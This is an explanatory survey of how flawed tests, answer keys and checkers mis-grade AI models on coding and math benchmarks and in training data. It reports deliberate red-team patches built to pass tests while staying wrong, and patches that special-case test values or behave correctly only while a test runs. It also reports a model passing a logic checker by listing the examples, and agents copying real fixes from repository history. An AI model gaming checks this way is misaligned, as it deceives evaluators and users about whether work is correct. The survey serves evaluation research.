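With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed, on 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, every passing patch was the gold patch or differed from it only trivially, so the attacker had written a correct fix when asked for a wrong one. On the other 11 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch, which gives a rate of 22.4%. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, counted all 14 tasks and reported 28.6%. The tests and the attacker's patches are the same in both versions, and the rate fell only because Rajan added the comparison with the gold patch.

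This mistake is easy to make because many fixes are only a line or two long, so the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. It is more common when the attacker isn't shown the fix it should avoid. When Rajan withheld the gold patch from a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it was shown the excerpt. The attacker may also have memorized some fixes, since OpenAI found contamination in this benchmark.

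Two of Sonnet 4's patches looked different from the gold patch but did the same thing on every input tried, so comparing the text isn't enough to tell whether patches behave differently. Running the code shows whether they behave differently on those inputs, but not which differences are errors. For example, one Django issue describes a problem that occurs when a user passes an empty list. The gold patch handles any empty collection, while one of the attacker's patches handles only the empty list. That patch counts as different, although it fixes the problem described in the issue.

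Other patches are plainly wrong. Some work only for the particular names or values in the test, and one behaves correctly only while the test is running. The rate for Sonnet 4 is 16.3% when counting only patches that a human reader judged to be cheats. A stricter automatic count includes only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the gold patch | Same, counting only inputs in the issue |
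|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. Every row uses the same tests, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% comes entirely from better attackers finding gaps that weaker ones miss. Repeated attempts find still more gaps. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but together the three runs succeeded on 35 different tasks. A low rate may therefore mean that the tests are good or that the attacker is weak. The sample is also narrow, because all 49 tasks come from two projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy.

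The rate also doesn't show how often models pass with wrong code when they are trying to solve the task. To measure that, Rajan examined Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. An attacker got a wrong patch past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but among 1,344 passing patches by leading models, reviewing models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The 0.9% is a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, used different runs and a different rule, and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. Datacurve's own figure of 0.3% is the share of wrong patches that pass, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.9% or the 43.5%, which are shares of passing patches or runs.

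A repaired benchmark can still accept wrong code. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Scale AI's repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, an attacker succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Weak tests may raise pass rates, but the effect is hard to isolate. Rajan compared 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that they passed the tasks where the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, had succeeded nearly 29 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this difference exists because some of the other tasks are almost impossible to pass. For instance, a test that requires an unstated function name blocks both wrong and correct patches. Among tasks the attacker could pass at all, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance in a single run (p = 0.09), but it was clearer with three runs combined (p = 0.014).

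### Wrong patches in training data

False passes have already entered the data that developers use to train coding models. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. Its creators trained a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 records of agents working on these tasks, and later released the records. They had kept only records whose patches passed the tests, so the model learned to imitate patches that passed, whether or not they were correct.

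Rajan checked 873 of these patches, one per task, from 12 projects. Most (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input described in the issue. The sample left out patches identical to the reference, so the error rate among all accepted patches should be somewhat lower.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed those 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 to be harmless variations and 18 to be unclear. One wrong patch removed security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have loaded. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so treating every difference as an error would have been unfair.

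The 6.9% depends on models' judgment, because no person labelled any of these patches. A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and judged another 32 to be wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the test inputs are Claude models, so they may share blind spots. The 12 projects are also not a random sample.

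The result was similar for R2E-Gym, a second public training set, whose tasks come from real changes to software projects. Of 485 accepted patches, 81 differed from the reference on an input in the issue. The first reviewer judged 26 (5.4% of the 485) to be wrong, and the second reviewer confirmed 25 of them. One patch made a website's cookie available to every subdomain even when the user had switched that option off.

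In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from NVIDIA, the reviewers found that only 9 of 384 rewarded patches (2.3%) were wrong. Two of the nine came from pull requests that combined the fix with unrelated work. The tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

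## Wrong answer keys and faulty answer checkers in reasoning tasks

A mathematics question for a language model usually has one stored answer, called the key, which a program called an answer checker compares with the model's final answer. If the key is wrong, even a perfect checker rejects every correct answer and accepts only the stored wrong one, so J for that question is zero or below. A faulty checker can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a trigonometry question with the key π/4 where the checker rejected 45°.

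### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by Epoch AI, reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. The prompt states what type of object the answer must be, often an integer, and the model submits a short Python function that returns it. Disputes about notation are therefore unlikely, and errors are more likely to be in the problem or the answer key.

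Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, and compared this with the error rate of the image benchmark ImageNet. The estimate was far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It planned a thorough human review of these flags and released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June.

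| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Part of the jump from 5% to 42% may come from a difference in definition, since the later figure covers every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed. But checking an answer key properly means solving the problem again, and few reviewers can take a day for each one, while a model can attempt all 350.

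Epoch AI's changelog gives only these counts, without sorting the errors into types such as wrong answers or missing assumptions. The website systems-analysis.ru describes changes to both the problem statements and the reference evaluation procedures. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts. Scores would be expected to rise if most of the errors had caused correct answers to fail. A wrong key also lowers the score of every model that would otherwise solve the problem, which helps to explain why the rankings changed so little. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of the new leaderboards.

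It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. It attributes most of the difference to answers that had been right all along. The counts in the table don't quite support this. A score of 35% is about 18 of 50 problems. Even if all 18 were among the 31 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, GPT-5.5 solved only 58% of those. If it solved the 12 corrected problems at the same rate, it would score about 58% on the new set, and if it solved all 12, it would score 70%. The 72.5% has an error margin of seven points, and the two scores date from different months, so different settings or chance probably account for some of the rise.

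### Humanity's Last Exam and older benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. In a project called HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues (2026) systematically checked the questions and sorted them into verified, revised and uncertain groups. Even in the verified group, some answers are open to dispute. *Theoria* (2026) presents a system that certifies some of a model's answers and declines the rest, and tests it on 185 text-only questions from that group. The system certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the key. *Theoria* counts the other nine as defensible because they differ from the key in convention, interpretation or how the answer was extracted.

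If that is right, 9% of the system's certified answers were marked wrong because of the answer key or the comparison, even though the questions had already been cleaned. But "defensible" is a weaker standard than "correct", because two readings of an ambiguous question can both be defensible. People who present a certification system also have a reason to judge its answers generously.

Older and easier benchmarks have wrong keys too. In 2025 Vendrow and colleagues re-labelled GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and several other benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions with fewer errors. Re-labelling matters most when models are close to a perfect score. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, and two models solve 99% and 97% of the sound questions. If both fail every question with a wrong key, they score 97.0% and 95.1%. The order is right, but the weaker model seems to make less than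 twice as many mistakes as the stronger one, when it really makes three times as many on the sound questions. This is a serious distortion for someone deciding which model is reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

Training sets have the same problem, sometimes at higher rates. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on steps in mathematical reasoning, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors. They also describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang (2026) collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct, either because the key was incomplete or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

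### How a checker refuses 0.5

Suppose the answer key is 1/2 and the model puts its final answer, 0.5, in a box, as is usual. A checker might then do the following.

1. It finds the box and extracts the text "0.5".
2. It tidies both texts, for instance by deleting spaces and dollar signs. Neither text changes.
3. It compares them character by character. They differ, and the simplest checkers stop here and return "wrong".
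4. A better checker converts both texts to numbers and compares the values. Python's standard conversion turns "0.5" into a number but raises an error on "1/2", because it does not carry out the division. If the program treats the error as a mismatch, the answer fails here.
5. A still better checker reads both texts as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and finds that the difference is zero. The answer passes.

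The last step works only if the program can parse both expressions. A stray full stop or an unfamiliar command can prevent parsing.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures how often answer checkers reject correct answers, without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin took 4,990 answer keys, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote each one in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Four checkers then compared each rewritten key with the original, and any rejection was certainly an error.

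Two of the checkers were configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, one for LaTeX, the standard markup for mathematics, and one for plain expressions. A third, from the DeepSeekMath project, tidies the text of the answers and compares it. The last compares answers as text, then as numbers, then using symbolic algebra, much like the steps above.

| Checker | Accepted, among forms it was designed for | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
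|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin's headline range of 53.8% to 95.2% comes from the middle column, which leaves out rewrites that she judged a checker was never meant to handle, so the four percentages don't cover the same rewrites. The right-hand column, calculated from her counts, includes every rewrite. The text comparison no longer leads there because it rejected every rewrite that used set notation or an unreduced fraction. The range is about as wide in both columns. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so anyone who reports a score without the configuration leaves out something that could change it considerably. Gupta and Joshi note that the method of extracting the answer alone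 can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. For example, it accepted ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The percentage is partly a result of the test's design, because half of all the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those, about the same as the 37.5% it rejected among rewrites in set notation. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce these variations equally often, so her percentages can't be converted into points on a benchmark.

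### Error rates on models' own answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When the checkers graded answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (a precision of at least 0.99). However, they rejected an average of 7% to 14% of the correct answers (a recall of 0.86 to 0.93).

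Recall was lower on harder material. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four sets, and from 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the complicated questions, whose answers are the hardest for rules to compare. One such answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the number of ways to choose 4 things out of n. The key gave it in the usual notation for combinations, and the checker failed to match the two.

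High precision doesn't guarantee a low rate of false passes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 900 are correct. A checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 accepts 810 correct answers and about 8 of the 100 wrong ones, or about 8%. If only 500 of the answers were correct, a checker with the same precision and recall would accept less than 1% of the wrong ones. The checkers probably do have few false passes, since their precision was above 0.99 on most of the sets, but almost any checker would have high precision when the model is very accurate.

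Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and ran a popular checker called Prime Verifier on them. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models reviewed these rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models' judgment on only one.

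The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while the 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues found is a share of correct answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues started with about a million answers. If nearly all the answers that Prime Verifier didn't reject were correct, the 87,000 false rejections are about a tenth of all correct answers, which is within Huang and colleagues' range. The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to reject.

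Some of the 87,000 are debatable. The most common cause was wording, as when the key was "any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as k < −5 where the key has the interval (−∞, −5). Few people would reject these answers. But the categories also include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a teacher who had asked for an exact answer might mark wrong. The two reviewing models and the human readers evidently accepted such approximations, but their agreement doesn't establish that the answers should count as correct.

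### Why answer checkers reject and code tests accept

An answer checker accepts an answer only if it can show that the answer equals the key. Correct answers can be written in many forms, and the checker wrongly rejects any form that its rules don't cover. Wrong answers rarely pass, because they would have to match the key. A code test suite, by contrast, accepts a program unless a test shows a difference from the expected behaviour, so it wrongly accepts a faulty program when no test exposes the fault.

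The over-strict code tests described earlier fit this explanation. A test that requires the exact text "0-0-0" from a date widget works like an answer checker and makes the same kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it compares and who built it than on whether it handles mathematics or code.

Language models that act as judges can recognise answers in unfamiliar forms, but they often accept wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Huang and colleagues found that several small models even accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer.

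Results vary widely between judges, though. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constructed cases. In the cases based on MATH-500, the model accepted every correct answer, including 14 in different notation, and rejected all six integers that were off by one. Across two sets of problems, its only errors were on three of the 60 empty answers. One reward model in the survey has the opposite fault, rejecting 39.2% of correct responses and accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones.

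### Rules and proofs that accept wrong answers

Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. In Xin's audit, the checker that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then as algebra accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. This tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but for a key of 10,000 it equals 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For a key of a million, it would accept any number within 100.

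Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected every one with a key below 10,000 and accepted the rest, so its overall false-pass rate, 16.0%, is the share of keys in her sample that were 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287 answers. The flaw is most serious for counting problems, where the answer is often a large integer and being off by one is a typical mistake. Large answers are also a common protection against lucky guesses, and accepting off-by-one answers weakens that protection.

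A checker can also accept a wrong answer because it tests only part of what the question asks. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model has to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the answer predicts the labels, so a list of the examples with their labels also passes. One model gave such lists on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

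Formal proof reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong, just as an answer key can.

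Suppose the problem is to show that if x² = 2, then x⁴ = 4. If the translator mistakenly declares x to be an integer, no x satisfies the condition, because no integer has a square of 2. The statement is then vacuously true, and a model can prove it by showing that no such x exists. The same argument would also prove that x⁴ = 5. A translator who writes "less than" where the problem has "at most" may instead make the statement false, in which case no proof exists.

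Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Some are empty statements or loopholes in the grading software, which inflate scores. Others are unprovable statements, which lower them. Only 398 findings come with a mechanical proof, so the total is better read as a count of suspected faults than of broken problems.

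Automatic translation can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that uses a model to translate each answer into a formal statement, then tries to prove that statement. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 1% or less for the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested. If the kernel works correctly, the proofs are valid, so the errors must come from the formal statements or another part of the system.

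## When flawed tests change the order of models

Most people consult a benchmark to find out which model is better. Flawed tests can make every score inaccurate and still leave the models in the right order, as long as the error rate is the same for every model. If the rates differ, a worse model can score higher than a better one.

### How test errors change a score

Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. The tests reject a share r of its correct answers and accept a share f of its wrong ones. Its score then consists of the correct answers that pass, p(1 − r), and the wrong answers that pass, (1 − p)f. Since J = 1 − f − r, the sum simplifies:

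score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − r)p = f + Jp.

A model that solves nothing scores f, and a model that solves everything scores 1 − r. (Anyone who knows f and J can also run the formula backwards to estimate p.)

If two models have the same f and r, the average difference between their scores is J times the true difference, because f cancels out. When J is positive, the better model still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. When J is zero, both models get the same score, and when J is negative, the worse model scores higher.

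For example, Model X solves 60% of the tasks, Model Y solves 55%, and the tests reject 10% of the correct answers of each.

| Wrong answers that pass | Score of Model X | Score of Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.58 | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.54 |
| 5% for X, 25% for Y | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56 | 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.61 |

With equal error rates, X's lead shrinks from five points to four. Chance variation stays about the same size, so detecting the lead with the same confidence takes roughly 1.6 times as many tasks (1/J²). With unequal rates, Y appears to be almost five points better. A smaller difference in rates than the table's can also reverse the order. If the tests accept 5% of X's wrong answers, Y scores higher than X once they accept more than about 14% of Y's.

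### Why error rates differ between models

Flawed tests can misgrade one model more often than another, even if each test treats both identically, because the models fail on different tasks. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that accept anything, two models that each solve 60 tasks can get different scores. A model that fails all 20 of the weakly tested tasks and 20 others scores 80, while one that fails only tasks with sound tests scores 60.

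Coding style can also affect the order of models. One Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The merged fix converts the password to text first. Patches from leading agents didn't do this in 25 cases, but they passed because the original test used only a text password. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) count these patches as wrong because they fail if the password is a number. That judgement is arguable, since their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Still, an agent that routinely converts its inputs would pass either way, so the choice of test affects some agents more than others.

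A model that has memorized an unstated name such as `edit_only` has fewer false rejections than one that has to guess it. An agent that stops working as soon as the reported case is fixed probably has more false passes, because it submits more partial fixes that weak tests accept. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed their stronger ones, and classed 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

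### Why flaws matter most near the top

The formula multiplies the rate of false rejections by p, so a given rate lowers a strong model's score more. Suppose two models solve 96% and 93% of the tasks, and the tests reject 8% of the stronger model's correct answers and 4% of the weaker one's. With no false passes, they score 88.3% and 89.3%, so the weaker model ranks first. If the models solved 30% and 27% instead, the same rejection rates would give 27.6% and 25.9%, and the stronger model would rank first.

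Leading models also have similar scores. At the end of 2025, the best entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 42 more tasks than the thirtieth, about half the number of tasks that OpenAI's audit later found flawed. Once nearly every model solves the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences in score come from the flawed ones.

### UTBoost

Liu and colleagues had already changed the order of some models on HumanEval by enlarging its tests. For SWE-bench, Yu, Zhu and colleagues used UTBoost in a four-step process to find wrong patches among the leaderboard submissions that had passed.

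1. GPT-4o read the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project, and chose where to add tests, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines.
2. It wrote new tests for that place, in 61 attempts per task.
3. The new tests ran on the gold patch and on the submitted patches that had passed the original tests. UTBoost flagged any difference in the results.
4. Two of the researchers read the flagged patches and tests and agreed on whether the original tests had been inadequate.

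The last step was meant to keep the new tests fair, because a valid patch can differ from the gold patch. It depended on the judgment of two people who had built the system, but they only had to review cases where the code behaved differently.

They found 176 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests exposed 170 of the patches on Lite and 92 on Verified. Correcting the faulty log parser exposed 79 on Verified, with little overlap, so nearly half of the errors there came from misread test results rather than weak tests.

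After the corrections, 18 of 44 entries on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%) changed rank. Most of the changes were small. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Seven of the Amazon agent's patches and three of devlo's no longer counted as correct, which left the two tied at 53.6%. Two other agents had been tied at 50.0% and ended up one task apart.

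Counting rank changes can make a small effect look large. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to the 30 leading entries from the end of 2025, 24 changed rank, although the average score fell by only 0.7 points. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.98, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

### SWE-ABS

SWE-ABS, which has the same first author as UTBoost, found far more wrong patches. It strengthens tests in two stages, using GPT-5 for both.

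In the first stage, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, then revises any that depend on details of the gold patch. For example, one draft test required the exact text of an error message, and the revised version checked only for essential words such as "expected" and "found". A program then identifies the lines of code that affect the patch or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

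The second stage resembles Rajan's attack. GPT-5 writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to catch them. One astropy task requires a file reader that accepts the marker "NO" in any mix of capital and small letters. A deliberately wrong patch recognised only "NO" and "no", and it passed because the tests didn't include "No".

Yu, Cao and colleagues took several precautions against tests that reject valid fixes. The gold patch had to pass every new test. If a generated patch behaved like the gold patch but failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test. A majority vote of three model judgments determined whether patches were equivalent, and it matched human labels in 98 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers also checked all 500 tasks by hand and corrected the 53 whose new tests were too strict.

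The 30 leading entries included 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The strengthened suite rejected 2,184 of them, from 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average, and the rank correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.82. (An appendix also gives 0.79, but the published ranks yield about 0.83.) The leader, an agent called TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

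The result doesn't depend much on the 53 corrected tasks. Excluding them leaves 206 strengthened tasks, with an average drop of 11.22 points and a rank correlation of 0.86.

The checks for fairness could still miss new tests that are too strict. GPT-5 made the equivalent patches by altering the gold patch, so they may not represent valid fixes with a quite different design. The review of 100 rejected patches sorted them by type of error, and none of the reported types covers patches that the new tests rejected unfairly. If some of the new tests are too strict, part of the change in the models' order comes from new false rejections.

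Chance also explains part of the change in order. If every passing patch had the same 19.8% chance of rejection, the drops in score would still vary between entries, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with the actual 2.0. Neighbouring entries were originally only about 0.3 points apart, so chance differences in which patches failed could have moved many of them. TRAE's fall from first place to fifth is therefore weaker evidence about TRAE than it seems.

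### Agents that use the same model

Some of the largest differences in the SWE-ABS results are between agents that use the same model. An agent is a model plus the software that gives it tools and information and determines when it has finished.

| Model and agent software | Original score | Strengthened score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Prometheus v1.2.1 | 74.4% | 58.4% | 13 to 17 |
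| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 to 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 56.8% | 15 to 22 |

Prometheus was 2.6 points ahead of OpenHands on the original tests and 2.8 points behind on the strengthened ones, although both used GPT-5. The order may have changed because some agent software makes the model check its work more thoroughly, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

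The order changes less when models run with similar software. Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that worked only through a command line, and none moved more than three places. This is partly because these models' scores were further apart, but the drops in score also varied less. They ranged from 15.0 to 19.0 points among the ten best of these models, compared with 10.6 to 18.4 among the 30 leading entries.

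Among the same 29 models, the rate of false passes differs across levels of ability. The last column below gives the share of each model's wrong answers that the original tests accepted, calculated from the model's two scores on the assumption that the strengthened tests are correct.

| Model | Original score | Strengthened score | Wrong answers originally accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 39% |
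| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3% |

A weak model's wrong patches probably miss the problem altogether, so almost any test catches them, while a strong model's are more often nearly right. The original tests therefore exaggerated the difference between strong and weak models. If both models' wrong patches had passed equally often, the tests would have understated it. Claude 4.5 Opus led GPT-4o by 51.2 points on the original tests and by 41.2 on the strengthened ones. These two models are too far apart for this to change their order, but a single false-pass rate for a whole benchmark can be badly wrong for a particular model.

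### The comparison of 134 submissions

UTBoost and SWE-ABS graded the same patches twice, so the tests were the main thing that changed. Rajan compared different tasks, using 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which makes the effect of weak tests harder to determine.

On average, the submissions passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks where an attacking model had got a wrong patch past the tests, and 25.7% of the other 21. Comparing only tasks that people had rated similarly difficult reduced the gap to 28.6 points. Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty to see whether chance could produce such a gap, and at most one set had a gap as large.

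Most of this gap exists because the vulnerable tasks can be passed at all. Rajan found this by making a simpler comparison, between the 32 tasks that the attacker could pass with at least one patch, correct or not, and the 17 that it couldn't pass. The 32 included all 28 vulnerable tasks, and the gap was almost the same, at 27.1 points.

The modest effect that remains among passable tasks is hard to measure. The attacker passed 39 tasks in at least one of three runs, and 35 of those were vulnerable, so only four tasks that were not vulnerable are left for comparison.

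The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement could simply mean that the vulnerable tasks are easier. In the first version of the paper, which flagged 14 tasks, the gap was 14.1 points and was positive for 123 submissions, but 8% of random sets of tasks matched that result. Three of the 14 tasks had been flagged by mistake, and removing them cut the gap to 7.6 points.

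These gaps are averages over all submissions, so they do not show that the order of models is wrong. Weak tests that raised every submission's score equally would leave the order unchanged.

### Artificial Analysis changes benchmarks

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because of copied solutions, and the order of the agents changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

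The index combined three benchmarks. If they had equal weight, as they do in the current version, the 11-point rise means that Codex scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 31.

Datacurve reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests wrongly rejected about 25% of correct patches, but that rate is too low to explain the jump. If Codex could really solve 64% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the tests would have had to reject more than half of its correct patches to bring its score down to 31%. They might have rejected Codex's correct patches unusually often, or the average might not apply to the tasks in the index, which used its own version of the benchmark, called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. Testing these explanations would require the error rates for each agent.

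The tasks changed as well. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines of code in DeepSWE, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes that DeepSWE's prompts are also shorter. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, the tests are hand-written, and agents have no internet access during the run. An agent might rank higher on DeepSWE because the tests are fairer, because it handles long tasks well, or because its competitors can no longer look up or remember the answers.

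Copying the real fix could have changed the order of models even if every test had been perfect. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, according to Datacurve, SWE-bench Pro's files included the project's full history, including the real fix, and Claude models had read it. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, but Scale AI's own review of SWE-bench Pro runs also found copying.

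A later change to the index comes closer to isolating the effect of the tests. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, to version 4.1 in November 2026. The new version has the same 66 tasks and instructions, but its developers corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions and made others harder to cheat. Artificial Analysis ran the new tests on each agent's saved output and ignored changes that came only from unstable results, so a difference between an agent's two Terminal-Bench scores should come mainly from the tests. Overall index scores are harder to compare because Artificial Analysis replaced another of the index's three benchmarks in the same update.

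## What random and systematic test errors do to a reward

A benchmark task whose tests reject every answer lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. In GRPO, tests that reject every answer or accept every answer give all rollouts the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. Training on the task wastes computing time but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction.

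Tests that misjudge only some rollouts do more harm, because GRPO compares each rollout with the others. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task. The table gives the advantages for different verdicts.

| Eight rollouts | Correct, passed | Correct, rejected | Wrong, passed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, no errors | +1.29 | – | – | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, one false pass | +1.00 | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
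| 3 correct, one false rejection | +1.73 | −0.58 | – | −0.58 |
| None correct, one false pass | – | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All correct, one false rejection | +0.38 | −2.65 | – | – |

When three of eight programs are correct, one false pass raises a wrong program's advantage from −0.77 to +1.00. It also lowers each correct program's advantage from +1.29 to +1.00, so the update reinforces the wrong program as strongly as each correct one. If none of the eight is correct, the false pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only program the update reinforces. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, about a third of groups with no correct program will contain at least one false pass.

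False rejections do the most damage on easy tasks. When all eight programs are correct and the tests reject one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65. On a benchmark, one wrong verdict in eight attempts changes the task's average score by one eighth, regardless of the other results.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

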